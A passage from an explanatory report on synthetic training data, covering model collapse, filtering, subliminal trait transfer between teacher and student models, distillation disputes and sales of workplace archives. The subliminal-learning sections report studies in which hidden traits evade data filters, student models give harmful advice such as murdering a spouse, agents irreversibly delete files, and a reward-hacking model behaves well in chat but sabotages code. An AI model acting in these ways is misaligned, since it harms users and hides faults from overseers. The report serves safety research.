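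These results contradict the strongest claims about collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues had found harm from as little as 1% synthetic data when training a model with 124 million parameters on children's stories. Kang and colleagues found harm from textbook-style text, in a pattern roughly consistent with collapse theory, but not from rephrased text. But the mixture with one-third textbook-style text eventually beat plain web text.

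The difference probably comes from the source of the information. A rewritten page still contains much of what its human author wrote, including unusual names and facts, as long as the rewriting model keeps them. For an invented chapter, a person supplies only the topic, and the model has to supply the rest from memory. Kang and colleagues note that Microsoft acknowledges limited factual grounding and a greater risk of hallucination in its report on Phi-4, a model that relies heavily on textbook-style data.

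If the speed-up held for frontier models, a training run would need only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens. At the current growth in training compute, that would delay the date when demand reaches the stock of human text by two to three years. But Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages, and rewriting a messy page also cleans it up. Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock already assumes good filtering, so it may include some of the same gain from cleaner text.

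The evidence does not establish 30% as a universal limit either. About two-thirds of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic, but many of those come from worked mathematics problems, a kind of text that Kang and colleagues did not test. They also tested only one round of training and did not evaluate safety.

### Checking synthetic text before training on it

Developers usually have a program, a person or another model reject the worst of what a model writes before they use the rest. This changes the theory, because the checker adds information that the generating model did not have.

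Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this for linear regression. A model generates data, a checker accepts or rejects each example, and the next model trains on what remains. Rejecting implausible examples reduces random error, so the first few rounds can improve the model. In the long run, though, the model converges on the checker's assumptions, including the mistaken ones.

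For example, suppose the correct answer is 0, the model's first estimate is 1, the checker's belief is −0.3, and each round halves the distance between the estimate and the checker's belief. The estimates are then 1, 0.35, 0.025, −0.14 and −0.22, and they eventually settle at −0.3. The estimate is almost correct after two rounds and then gets steadily worse, but a developer who stopped testing at that point would not notice the decline.

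The team also tried the method on images of handwritten digits, starting with a generator trained on 500 real images and keeping the best 10% of the output for each digit over 40 rounds. With a checker trained on 60,000 real images, the final generator had an error score of 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker checkers, progress stopped early or reversed. Even the strong checker tended to reject the kinds of digit that were hardest to generate, so a quality filter can itself remove rare content.

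In a third test, a small language model learned to summarise news from its own summaries. Its score improved for several rounds and then levelled off when the summaries were filtered, but fluctuated around its starting point when they weren't. The filter compared each summary with one written by a person, so much of the improvement may have come from human text. A developer with no reference answers would have to rely on a less dependable judge.

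In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations, restarting from the original base models each time so that only the data changed. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, in a pattern close to one linguists have measured in people. Regular word forms also replaced irregular ones in English, German and Turkish.

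They also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without filtering, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a test that ended at the third generation would have shown an improvement. Keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model rated best prevented the fall, but keeping a random 70% did not.

Filtering for general quality may not fix particular weaknesses. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on accumulated synthetic problems and estimated its mastery of separate skills in school mathematics. The model improved in some skills it was already good at, such as questions about money, and got worse in some it had been weak in, such as algebra and scheduling. They call this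 a "polarization of competence".

Their remedy was to find the skills a model lacked and generate training problems for those skills. In one test, this method raised a small Qwen model's average score on four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, while training on human data raised it to 71.9%. The differences are modest, but they suggest that developers can use synthetic data to narrow gaps in a model's skills rather than widen them.

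### Models that train on each other

Most theory assumes a single model trained on its own output. In practice, one company's model may be trained on the output of another's, and both may later be trained on web pages that either model generated. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these relationships as a network, with an arrow from each source of training data to the model trained on it.

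They call a source stable if it never changes. It can be a supply of human data or a finished model that nobody retrains. If several models keep retraining on each other and no stable source feeds into the loop, even indirectly, they all collapse, and so does any model outside the loop that keeps learning from them. They say a model collapses when its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

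A model that gets most of its data from people still collapses if it takes a fixed share from an unstable loop. In one example, adding a single arrow turns a stable teacher into a learner, and every model downstream of it, previously safe, collapses. But a model trained entirely on synthetic text can avoid collapse if its teacher's information comes from stable sources.

The proofs cover regression and similar statistical methods, not large language models. They describe what happens after unlimited rounds of training, and they assume that training sets do not grow too fast. Still, they suggest that it would be useful for a developer to record what its teacher model had learned from. A fixed release of Qwen3 counts as a stable source for the K2 Team, even though nobody outside Alibaba knows its training data. If future versions of both models learned from each other, the outcome would depend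 on whether they still received human data.

### What losing rare content could do to safety

Nearly all of these studies measure prediction error, image quality or test scores. They do not measure whether a model becomes more sycophantic or more inclined to cause harm, or whether a teacher model's traits can pass to a student model through unrelated text. Losing rare content could still affect safety in several ways, but the evidence for each covers only some of the steps between missing text and harm.

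| Possible harm | What researchers have measured | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of minority views | Rare grammatical forms disappear first, as Guo and colleagues found | That the opinions and dialects of small groups disappear in the same way |
| Loss of rare facts | Generated faces lose glasses and accessories, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found | That large language models lose medical or technical facts after realistic training |
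| Miscalibration, meaning confidence that does not match accuracy | Refitted bell curves make unusual values look far too unlikely | That language models become overconfident about rare events |
| Weaker handling of unusual situations | Weak mathematical skills get weaker, as Luo and colleagues found | That models handle emergencies or unfamiliar safety problems less well |

Shumailov and colleagues argue that fairness depends on predicting rare events well, because such events often concern marginalised groups. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Views that are common in the world can also be rare in a training set, as with opinions in a language that has few websites. For such views, the loss may begin when developers select the original text, before any model generates text.

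The loss of facts is easier to connect to honesty. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes language models that lose facts but stay fluent when trained on their own output. A model that lacks the relevant fact can admit that it does not know or make something up. An invented side effect is harder for a user to spot in a confident paragraph than in garbled text. How often a model makes things up also depends on its post-training, which these experiments did not study.

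Ordinary tests could easily miss the problem. Suppose rare material makes up 1% of a test set and a model's loss on it rises from 3.0 to 3.6. The average loss rises by only 0.006, and a slight improvement on everything else would hide that increase. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish the average error from the error on rare data. To measure the error on rare data, a developer would have to choose in advance which rare facts, languages and situations to test, and could still overlook some that matter.

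Losing rare content could sometimes make models safer. Instructions for making a weapon are also rare in ordinary text, and some developers filter out dangerous material on purpose. A rewriting model might leave out abuse, private details or dangerous procedures along with useful facts. Sampling error can remove rare content whether it is harmful or useful, so the net effect on safety could be good or bad.

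Provenance records cannot prevent any of this by themselves. Someone who logged every number in the bell-curve example would still end up with the same narrow curve. But the records help with the remedies, because a developer who wants to keep human text and control the share of synthetic text needs to know which is which. Shumailov and colleagues expect this need to favour companies that collected web text before AI writing became common, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already have such collections. A newcomer starting from today's web would have to work out which pages people wrote.

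## Traits that pass from one model to another through synthetic data

Synthetic text can lose rare facts. It can also pass on traits of the model that wrote it, even when the text never mentions those traits. Researchers call this transfer subliminal learning. A developer could read every line of a dataset, find nothing wrong, and still train a model that behaves worse.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

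In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a copy of an ordinary model a preference for owls, usually through a system prompt (an instruction the model receives before any conversation) and sometimes through fine-tuning. This copy, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. The team discarded any output that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The fine-tuning data contained no words about animals, yet the student often chose the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

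Nature published a longer version in April 2026. In that version, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The figure was 12% for control students, whose teacher had no favourite. The control was needed because fine-tuning on numbers could by itself have changed the model's preferences. Teachers that wrote computer code instead of numbers also passed on their preferences.

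Misalignment, here a general tendency to give harmful answers, spread in the same way. The team used a malicious teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its output. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the team kept only correct answers with harmless-looking reasoning. The students still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. One student advised a user who was fed up with her husband to kill him, which gave Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* its title. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from a malicious teacher, and up to 29.55% of the students' answers were misaligned.

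Traits seem to pass between models even when the data contains no recognizable clues to them. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, suspected in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that the filters had missed something, but the researchers had looked for clues by hand and with other models and found none. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at picking out the ones linked to a trait. Number lists from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano also passed a preference to another copy of that model but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which should have picked up an overlooked reference to owls just as easily.

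In the discussion under their post, Cloud and colleagues mention that they could not transfer wealth-seeking behaviour, and that a student whose teacher favours owls might come to favour other birds too. A reader who repeated the experiment found that the student also named the owl more often as its least favourite animal, in about 1% of answers instead of almost never. So part of what the student learned may have been a tendency to say "owl".

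### Why the starting weights matter

A toy example shows how a model's weights, or parameters, can link two unrelated behaviours. Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its liking for owls is a + 2b, and the number it tends to write is a + b. Training on owls raises a to 0.1 and b to 0.2, so the liking rises to 0.5 and the number to 0.3.

A student with the same wiring now learns to copy only the number. Both parameters affect the number equally, so training raises each to 0.15. The student's liking for owls is then 0.45, although it never trained on anything about owls. In a different model, where the liking for owls is a − b, copying the same number would leave the liking at zero.

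Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that made the teacher, and Δ_S the student's first small step toward copying the teacher's outputs. If both started from the same weights and the student minimises squared error, then

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η × average of |f_T(x) − f₀(x)|² ≥ 0.

Here f₀(x) and f_T(x) are the outputs of the original model and the teacher for an input x, and η is the step size. A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher came to favor owls in its outputs by training on sentences about owls, the student also gets better at predicting those sentences, or at least no worse, whatever the inputs x are about.

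The theorem covers a single tiny training step in which the student copies the teacher's full output probabilities, with no filtering, whereas the experiments used many steps, sampled text and filters. The theorem also sets no minimum on how far the student moves toward the teacher, so the movement could be almost zero. Cloud wrote that the theorem alone would not have led the team to expect the experimental results.

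The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. The gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between them, so training the student to close that gap on lists of numbers need not move it toward a preference for owls.

The team also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits without seeing any images of them or copying the teacher's scores for them. The Nature version added replications on Google's Gemma models and some transfer between digit networks with different starting weights, according to DAIR.AI's summary, *Subliminal Learning*. The abstract of the Nature paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore states the condition more loosely, as the "same (or behaviourally matched)" base models.

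### Replications and unrelated models

The effect is real, but it varies with the model, the trait and the type of data. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. Gemma showed a smaller effect, and Ministral showed almost none. Even with Qwen, number lists from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers made students less likely to name those animals. Preferences also passed less well through chess moves than through numbers.

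The training also had side effects. Qwen students of teachers that favoured an animal gave a proper answer only about half the time, down from 99%. Students of teachers that favoured a politician became less likely to refuse political questions, so a student can pick up a seemingly harmless preference and also become less cautious.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much teacher and student must have in common for a trait to pass between them. They worked mainly with Pythia and OLMo, two open model families with versions that differ only in starting weights, pretraining text or the order of that text. They ran thousands of number-list experiments and counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did.

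| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

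Transfer between unrelated models was much weaker, but it happened far more often than chance would explain. Shared starting weights therefore strengthen transfer but are not strictly necessary for it. The largest cross-model effects in Pythia often came after fine-tuning long enough to harm the student's general language ability, which a developer would try to avoid.

Tang and colleagues found a much smaller difference between related and unrelated pairs of models with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. When the team left animal names out of the calculation in a related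 test, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, which a developer has for its own models and for open ones but usually not for a rival's chat service.

### What carries the trait

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed early on that traits transfer because some tokens are entangled. Prompting a model to like owls also makes it slightly more likely to write "087", and a student model that learns to write "087" becomes slightly more likely to say "owl". Other researchers later showed that traits still transfer without such tokens.

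Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour toward a trait. The team found that a prompt telling the teacher to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. Removing the direction while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated transfer, and adding it without any prompt still gave students the preference. For four of the 16 animals, adding the direction did not change the original Qwen model's favourite, and no student learned to prefer those four.

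Liu and colleagues tracked the drift along such a direction during training. They scored each number list by how much the teacher's biased prompt raised its probability. The scores correlated only weakly with the effect of a single training step (0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps, though, groups of lists with higher scores moved the student further, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.85. The trait builds up from many examples that each look harmless, so an inspector who judges them one at a time is likely to miss it.

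Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest that a model's liking for owls changes the lists of numbers it writes because of an accidental link in its weights. If the link came from meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, random noise in the weights should weaken it. They added noise to a model and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Their explanation also fits the weak transfer between unrelated models, which mostly lack the accidental links that copies of one model share.

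These accounts conflict on several points. Blank and colleagues found steering vectors in students whose teachers had only received a prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe found them only when the teacher had been steered with a vector. Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, a training method that adjusts the step size for each parameter. Tang and colleagues got transfer without one, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites other work that did too. Nief (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, calls the effect a fragile product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model. Tang and colleagues also saw the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not essential, but the results from Ministral support Nief's claim that the effect is fragile.

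The signal may sometimes lie partly in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only those frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A developer who knew which model the teacher was might detect such a skew by comparing the training data with text from an unbiased copy of that model. The comparison might still fail, since a simple classifier that Van der Weijden and colleagues trained to separate the numbers of a teacher biased toward pandas from ordinary ones scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

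### Agents that learn to delete

Unlike a favourite animal, a habit of deleting files is a safety problem. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for safe jobs, such as reading files and producing reports. The team discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student model on the rest.

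The student model was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs that gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so chance had a large effect on the results.

Part of this increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because short plans teach a model to act at once instead of investigating. In a stricter control, the teacher learned the original 150 tasks with a reversible action in place of each deletion, and the student reached 6.9%.

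The difference remained when the agents could look around before acting and their actions took effect. The biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the student of the teacher that chose reversible actions and 6.4% for the original model. On TerminalBench, a more realistic test, the student of a teacher with a related bad habit showed it in only two of 26 tasks, which could be chance. Explicit prohibitions still mostly worked, and a habit that depended on a trigger phrase did not transfer.

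Transfer to a different model family was weaker and less reliable. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the destructive rate averaged 25.5% against a baseline of 16.2%, but it was only 3.6% in one of the three runs.

A second filter, which used another model to detect any hint of destruction, removed one more plan and did not reduce the transfer. The researchers suspect that filtering may even have contributed to the transfer. The filters discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, and almost none of the control teachers'. The remaining plans therefore covered a different mix of tasks, and a student might learn from that difference even if every plan was harmless. Larger models lost less data to filtering and still picked up the habit, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

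### The teacher as part of the record

A good enough reader can in principle find what is wrong with ordinary text without knowing who wrote it. This isn't true of text from models, because subliminal learning depends on the relationship between the teacher and the student. The same list of numbers can change GPT-4.1 nano but be harmless to Qwen. The Nature paper therefore recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and training data as well as behaviour.

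A useful record would therefore list the teacher's exact version, its base model, any system prompt or fine-tuning, and the outputs that filters removed. It should also show whether the student learned from the teacher's text or from its probabilities. A model's public name is not enough, because a company may generate data with an experimental version that it later corrects or abandons. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model misaligned at any stage of its development could pass the problem to later versions through the data it generates.

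Even a full test of the teacher's behaviour would not fully reveal what it passes on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference either at the start or at the end. The teachers ended up about equally biased, but those trained on documents that stated it at the end passed on much more of the bias. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires knowing its training data as well as its stated preferences.

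| Teacher | What the developer can record | Risk of hidden transfer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier model | Version, prompts, training history and discarded outputs | Highest, if the student comes from the same base model | Faults that no test has found |
| An open model | Exact weights, prompts and outputs | High if the student comes from the same base model, otherwise low for text | Often the teacher's training data |
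| A rival's model, without permission | Prompts and the answers received | Probably low for text, because the base models differ | Exact version, hidden instructions and training history |

Of the sources in this table, text from a company's own previous model is the best documented, but it also carries the highest risk of hidden transfer because the previous and new models are often closely related. The records do not prevent the transfer, but if a fault appears in the new model, the company can use them to test the previous model again and find everything else it wrote.

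It is also unclear how these results apply to pretraining. The experiments involved fine-tuning existing models, typically on 10,000 to 30,000 short examples, whereas the K2 Team pretrained a new model on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The new model's teachers, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, came from other companies, so hidden transfer per token should be weak, but none of the experiments used close to that many tokens.

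### Copying a rival's model

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The dispute between companies is about training on a competitor's outputs in violation of its terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

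In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and tied 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation that month. None of these disclosures measures how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

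Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times by the time the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations are meant to curb China's technological progress. Neither point answers the specific claim about fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

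A general shortage of text probably doesn't explain the 151 million exchanges, because they would add little to a training set. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. At 10,000 tokens each, they would still be only about 4%. Anthropic says the February campaigns targeted Claude's strongest abilities, such as programming, tool use and agentic reasoning. If the accusations are right, the developers wanted examples of skilled work that the web doesn't supply and that would have been slow and expensive for them to produce. That would be a shortage of a particular kind of text, though cost and competition probably mattered as much.

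Anthropic argues that models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, though it gives no test results. The argument is plausible because a developer that collects programming answers gets few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. Some of a company's protections are also separate programs that monitor the model, and copying the model's answers would not reproduce them. If hidden traits pass only weakly between unrelated models, the new model would learn little of Claude's good behavior unless the copied answers showed it openly.

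The prompts matter as well as the teacher model. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer users away from those topics. A record of that data that named Claude as the teacher but left out the prompts would be misleading.

A developer that trained on a rival's model in breach of its terms has a reason not to name that teacher model in a public summary of its training data. Such secrecy can also make other people's records wrong. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories sent their customers' prompts to Claude and presented the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). A customer who saved those answers as training data would have unknowingly recorded the wrong teacher model.

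### When the teacher behaves well

The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones. A student that starts from the same weights as an honest, careful teacher should become at least slightly more honest and careful when trained on the teacher's text. Synthetic text from such a teacher could therefore be safer than web text, which includes plenty of open hostility and deceit and a growing amount of writing from unidentified models.

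The experiment with agents offers some support. On tasks where deletion was the correct action, the student of the reversible teacher chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1% for the original model. Dang and colleagues caution that this may be ordinary imitation, because their filter removed only destructive words and left examples of reversible actions in the data. Imitation is acceptable for a developer who wants a careful model, but some of those tasks involved accounts that policy required the agent to remove, so the student was cautious when it should have deleted them. On ambiguous tasks, it was slightly more destructive than the original model.

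So using a good teacher is best justified when its text openly shows the behaviour the developer wants. A student can copy an answer that admits uncertainty or corrects a user's mistake, whatever weights the student started from, and a reviewer can check that answer. Hidden transfer is a much less dependable way to improve a model. It failed for some simple traits, and according to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues tested only simple preferences besides misalignment, so a trait as complicated as honesty may not pass on intact.

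A developer also has to know that its teacher model is good. The reward-hacking model that Anthropic's researchers trained behaved well in chats but sabotaged code when it worked as an agent. If a developer had tested it only in chats and then trained a student with the same base model on its reasoning, the student might have learned the same behavior, even with complete records and text that looked clean. Oskar Hollinsworth, a safety researcher who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science that such accidents are more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies.

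Liu and colleagues penalised the student during training whenever it drifted too far along the direction linked to malicious answers. This cut the share of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy on the number task, but they needed to know what was wrong with the teacher to find that direction. A developer who knows which model was the teacher can at least look for its faults before training the student, and can test both models on the same ambiguous tasks afterwards.

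## Workplace records and user conversations

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers would train on private messages at large scale, because of legal obstacles and because the messages are split between rival platforms. Those reasons apply to messages between friends, but much less to an employer's archive, where one company holds the emails, chats, documents and code and can treat them as an asset to sell. In August 2026, Google agreed to buy such an archive from a bankrupt airline. Brokers were already selling smaller archives from failed startups, and the large chat services were already training on conversations with their own users.

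### The Spirit Airlines sale

Spirit Airlines, a low-cost US carrier, stopped flying in May 2026 and began selling its assets. Google won the auction for the airline's business data with a $10 million bid (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). Mercor, which recruits experts and supplies data to AI developers, bid $7.5 million and would have been next in line if the sale had fallen through.

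The archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million items from Microsoft Teams, the airline's chat system. The inventory in TechRadar's *Google's $10 million bid to buy old business data from Spirit Airlines* also lists 176,000 employee records going back to 1986, 3.4 million payroll records, 148,000 tax forms and about 30 million lines of code. Spirit kept 97.5 million passenger profiles and 50.2 million loyalty records out of the sale. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a court filing released in November gave higher totals of 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items.

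Google said it would receive no personal information, because an outside company would remove it first. Under the original terms, a court-appointed ombudsman would oversee the removal, and Google promised never to intentionally re-identify anyone. Anyone who bought access from Google would supposedly have to follow the same terms, according to Ars Technica's *Flight attendants freaked out* (2026).

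The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, the cabin crew's union, objected within days but did not ask the court to stop the sale. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reported the union's argument that the privacy terms protected customers, although most of the sensitive material concerned employees. The union also argued that removing a name does not make a record harmless. Its filing, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, cites disciplinary letters, requests for leave and complaints about staffing as examples. The court postponed its approval hearing to 9 September, according to ch-aviation, and a rival bidder offered $12.5 million in the meantime.

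In October, 121 members of Congress joined the dispute (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). In a letter, they asked the companies to leave out employee information as far as possible, let the affected workers help design the de-identification, and exclude reports from voluntary safety programmes (Members of Congress, 2026). Airlines rely on pilots and crew to report their own mistakes, and employees may stop doing so if they expect a technology company to read the reports.

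Google then accepted stricter terms, and the union withdrew its objection on 9 November. Shepardson reported the agreement the next day in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (2026). In *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026), the union, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, credited a coalition of unions and public interest groups and called the result historic.

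The new terms exclude health and medical data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, must review the de-identified data. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). Lane found that the procedures for preparing the data comply with data protection law.

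A union won the protections through bargaining, and most American workers do not have a union. A bill in Washington state, the Worker Data Privacy Act, would prohibit the sale of workplace records even after de-identification (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, says current state law lets employers treat workers' messages like scrap metal.

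The Spirit archive has a well-documented origin but lacks the writers' permission. De-identification deliberately removes some of the information about that origin, which protects employees but makes it harder to find and delete one person's messages later.

### A market in failed companies

Spirit's archive was unusually large, but the trade was already growing. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* describes the closure of cielo24, a captioning company that sold 13 years of chats, emails and task records for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, brokered the sale and opened a marketplace called Asset Hub in April 2026.

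By October, Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for the code of a failed cryptocurrency company and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace data.

Protege, which helps companies judge whether they can sell their data, trades on a larger scale. It had handled at least $100 million in deals by August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period a year earlier, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* in the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报 (2026). The same article reports that Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot. Warmly's founder turned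 down that offer and several similar ones.

Many buyers want the archives for reinforcement learning environments. Surge AI, a data company, uses them to build simulated workplaces where agents practise. In one exercise described by Gizmodo, the agent plans a colleague's birthday celebration. SimpleClosure lists both builders of such environments and leading AI laboratories among its buyers.

Some sales involve the author's agreement. In June 2026 Google invited certain Android developers to sell it the code behind their apps, and the developers could refuse. But when a founder sells a company's chat history, the employees, customers and contractors who wrote the messages usually cannot refuse.

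### Scarce text or scarce records of work

Bobby Samuels, Protege's chief executive, told reporters that AI labs had basically scraped the whole internet and now needed real interactions between people, but he profits from that demand. Forbes repeats Ilya Sutskever's similar claim of "peak data", which does not fit the disclosed dataset sizes.

The archives are also too small to replace the web. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* reports that the company has analysed more than 3 billion tokens from about 100 companies, or about 30 million per company. At that rate, a developer would need the records of about 500,000 companies to match the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain K2-Horizon.

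Spirit's archive is larger but still modest. If an average email has 200 tokens and an average Teams message has 20, 100 million emails and 500 million messages come to 30 billion tokens, or 0.2% of K2-Horizon's pretraining text. The higher totals from the November filing would raise the share to about 2.6%, before anyone removed duplicates or excluded records.

A better explanation is that agents need records of work that nobody put on the web. The Chinese newspaper gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, engineers discuss the cause in chat, an email announces the fix, and the code history shows what changed. These records show how people solved the problem, whereas a public help page would usually give only the answer. *Why Google Bid $10 Million for a Failed Airline’s Data* (Perrigo, 2026) also connects the Spirit purchase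 to plans for automating office work.

The buyers want more than volume, which fits this explanation. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, Nick Heiner, who leads work on environments at Surge AI, looks for varied and detailed conversations. A single rich Slack archive can be more valuable than another company's chats, email and calendars combined.

Developers have alternatives to real workplace data. Micro1, another data company, sells a mock holding company in which agents can practise financial work and calendar management. Micro1's founder, Ali Ansari, told Forbes that model companies need the noise of real workplaces to test their models accurately. He may be right, since invented offices tend to leave out forgotten attachments and contradictory instructions. But MIT Technology Review found that no company had published tests comparing real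 workplace data with the alternatives.

A useful experiment would train two copies of the same agent for the same number of attempts, one in a real company's archive and one in an invented company, and then test both at a third company. If the agent trained in the invented company did as well, developers would have little reason to buy private records. Until someone publishes such a test, the prices of these records are evidence only of what buyers hope the data is worth.

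### How chats enter training

Chatbot companies don't need to buy conversations, because their users produce them. A developer can use a chat as text for a model to imitate, as a source of realistic requests, or as evidence of which answers people like. The table shows the main consumer terms at the end of 2025, though companies revise them often.

| Service | Training on consumer chats | How long the company keeps chats | Main exclusions |
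|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Users choose, but the switch is preset to allow it | Up to five years if the user allows training, normally 30 days otherwise | Business, government and education plans, and access through the programming interface |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | On unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | Business, enterprise and education plans, and the programming interface, by default |
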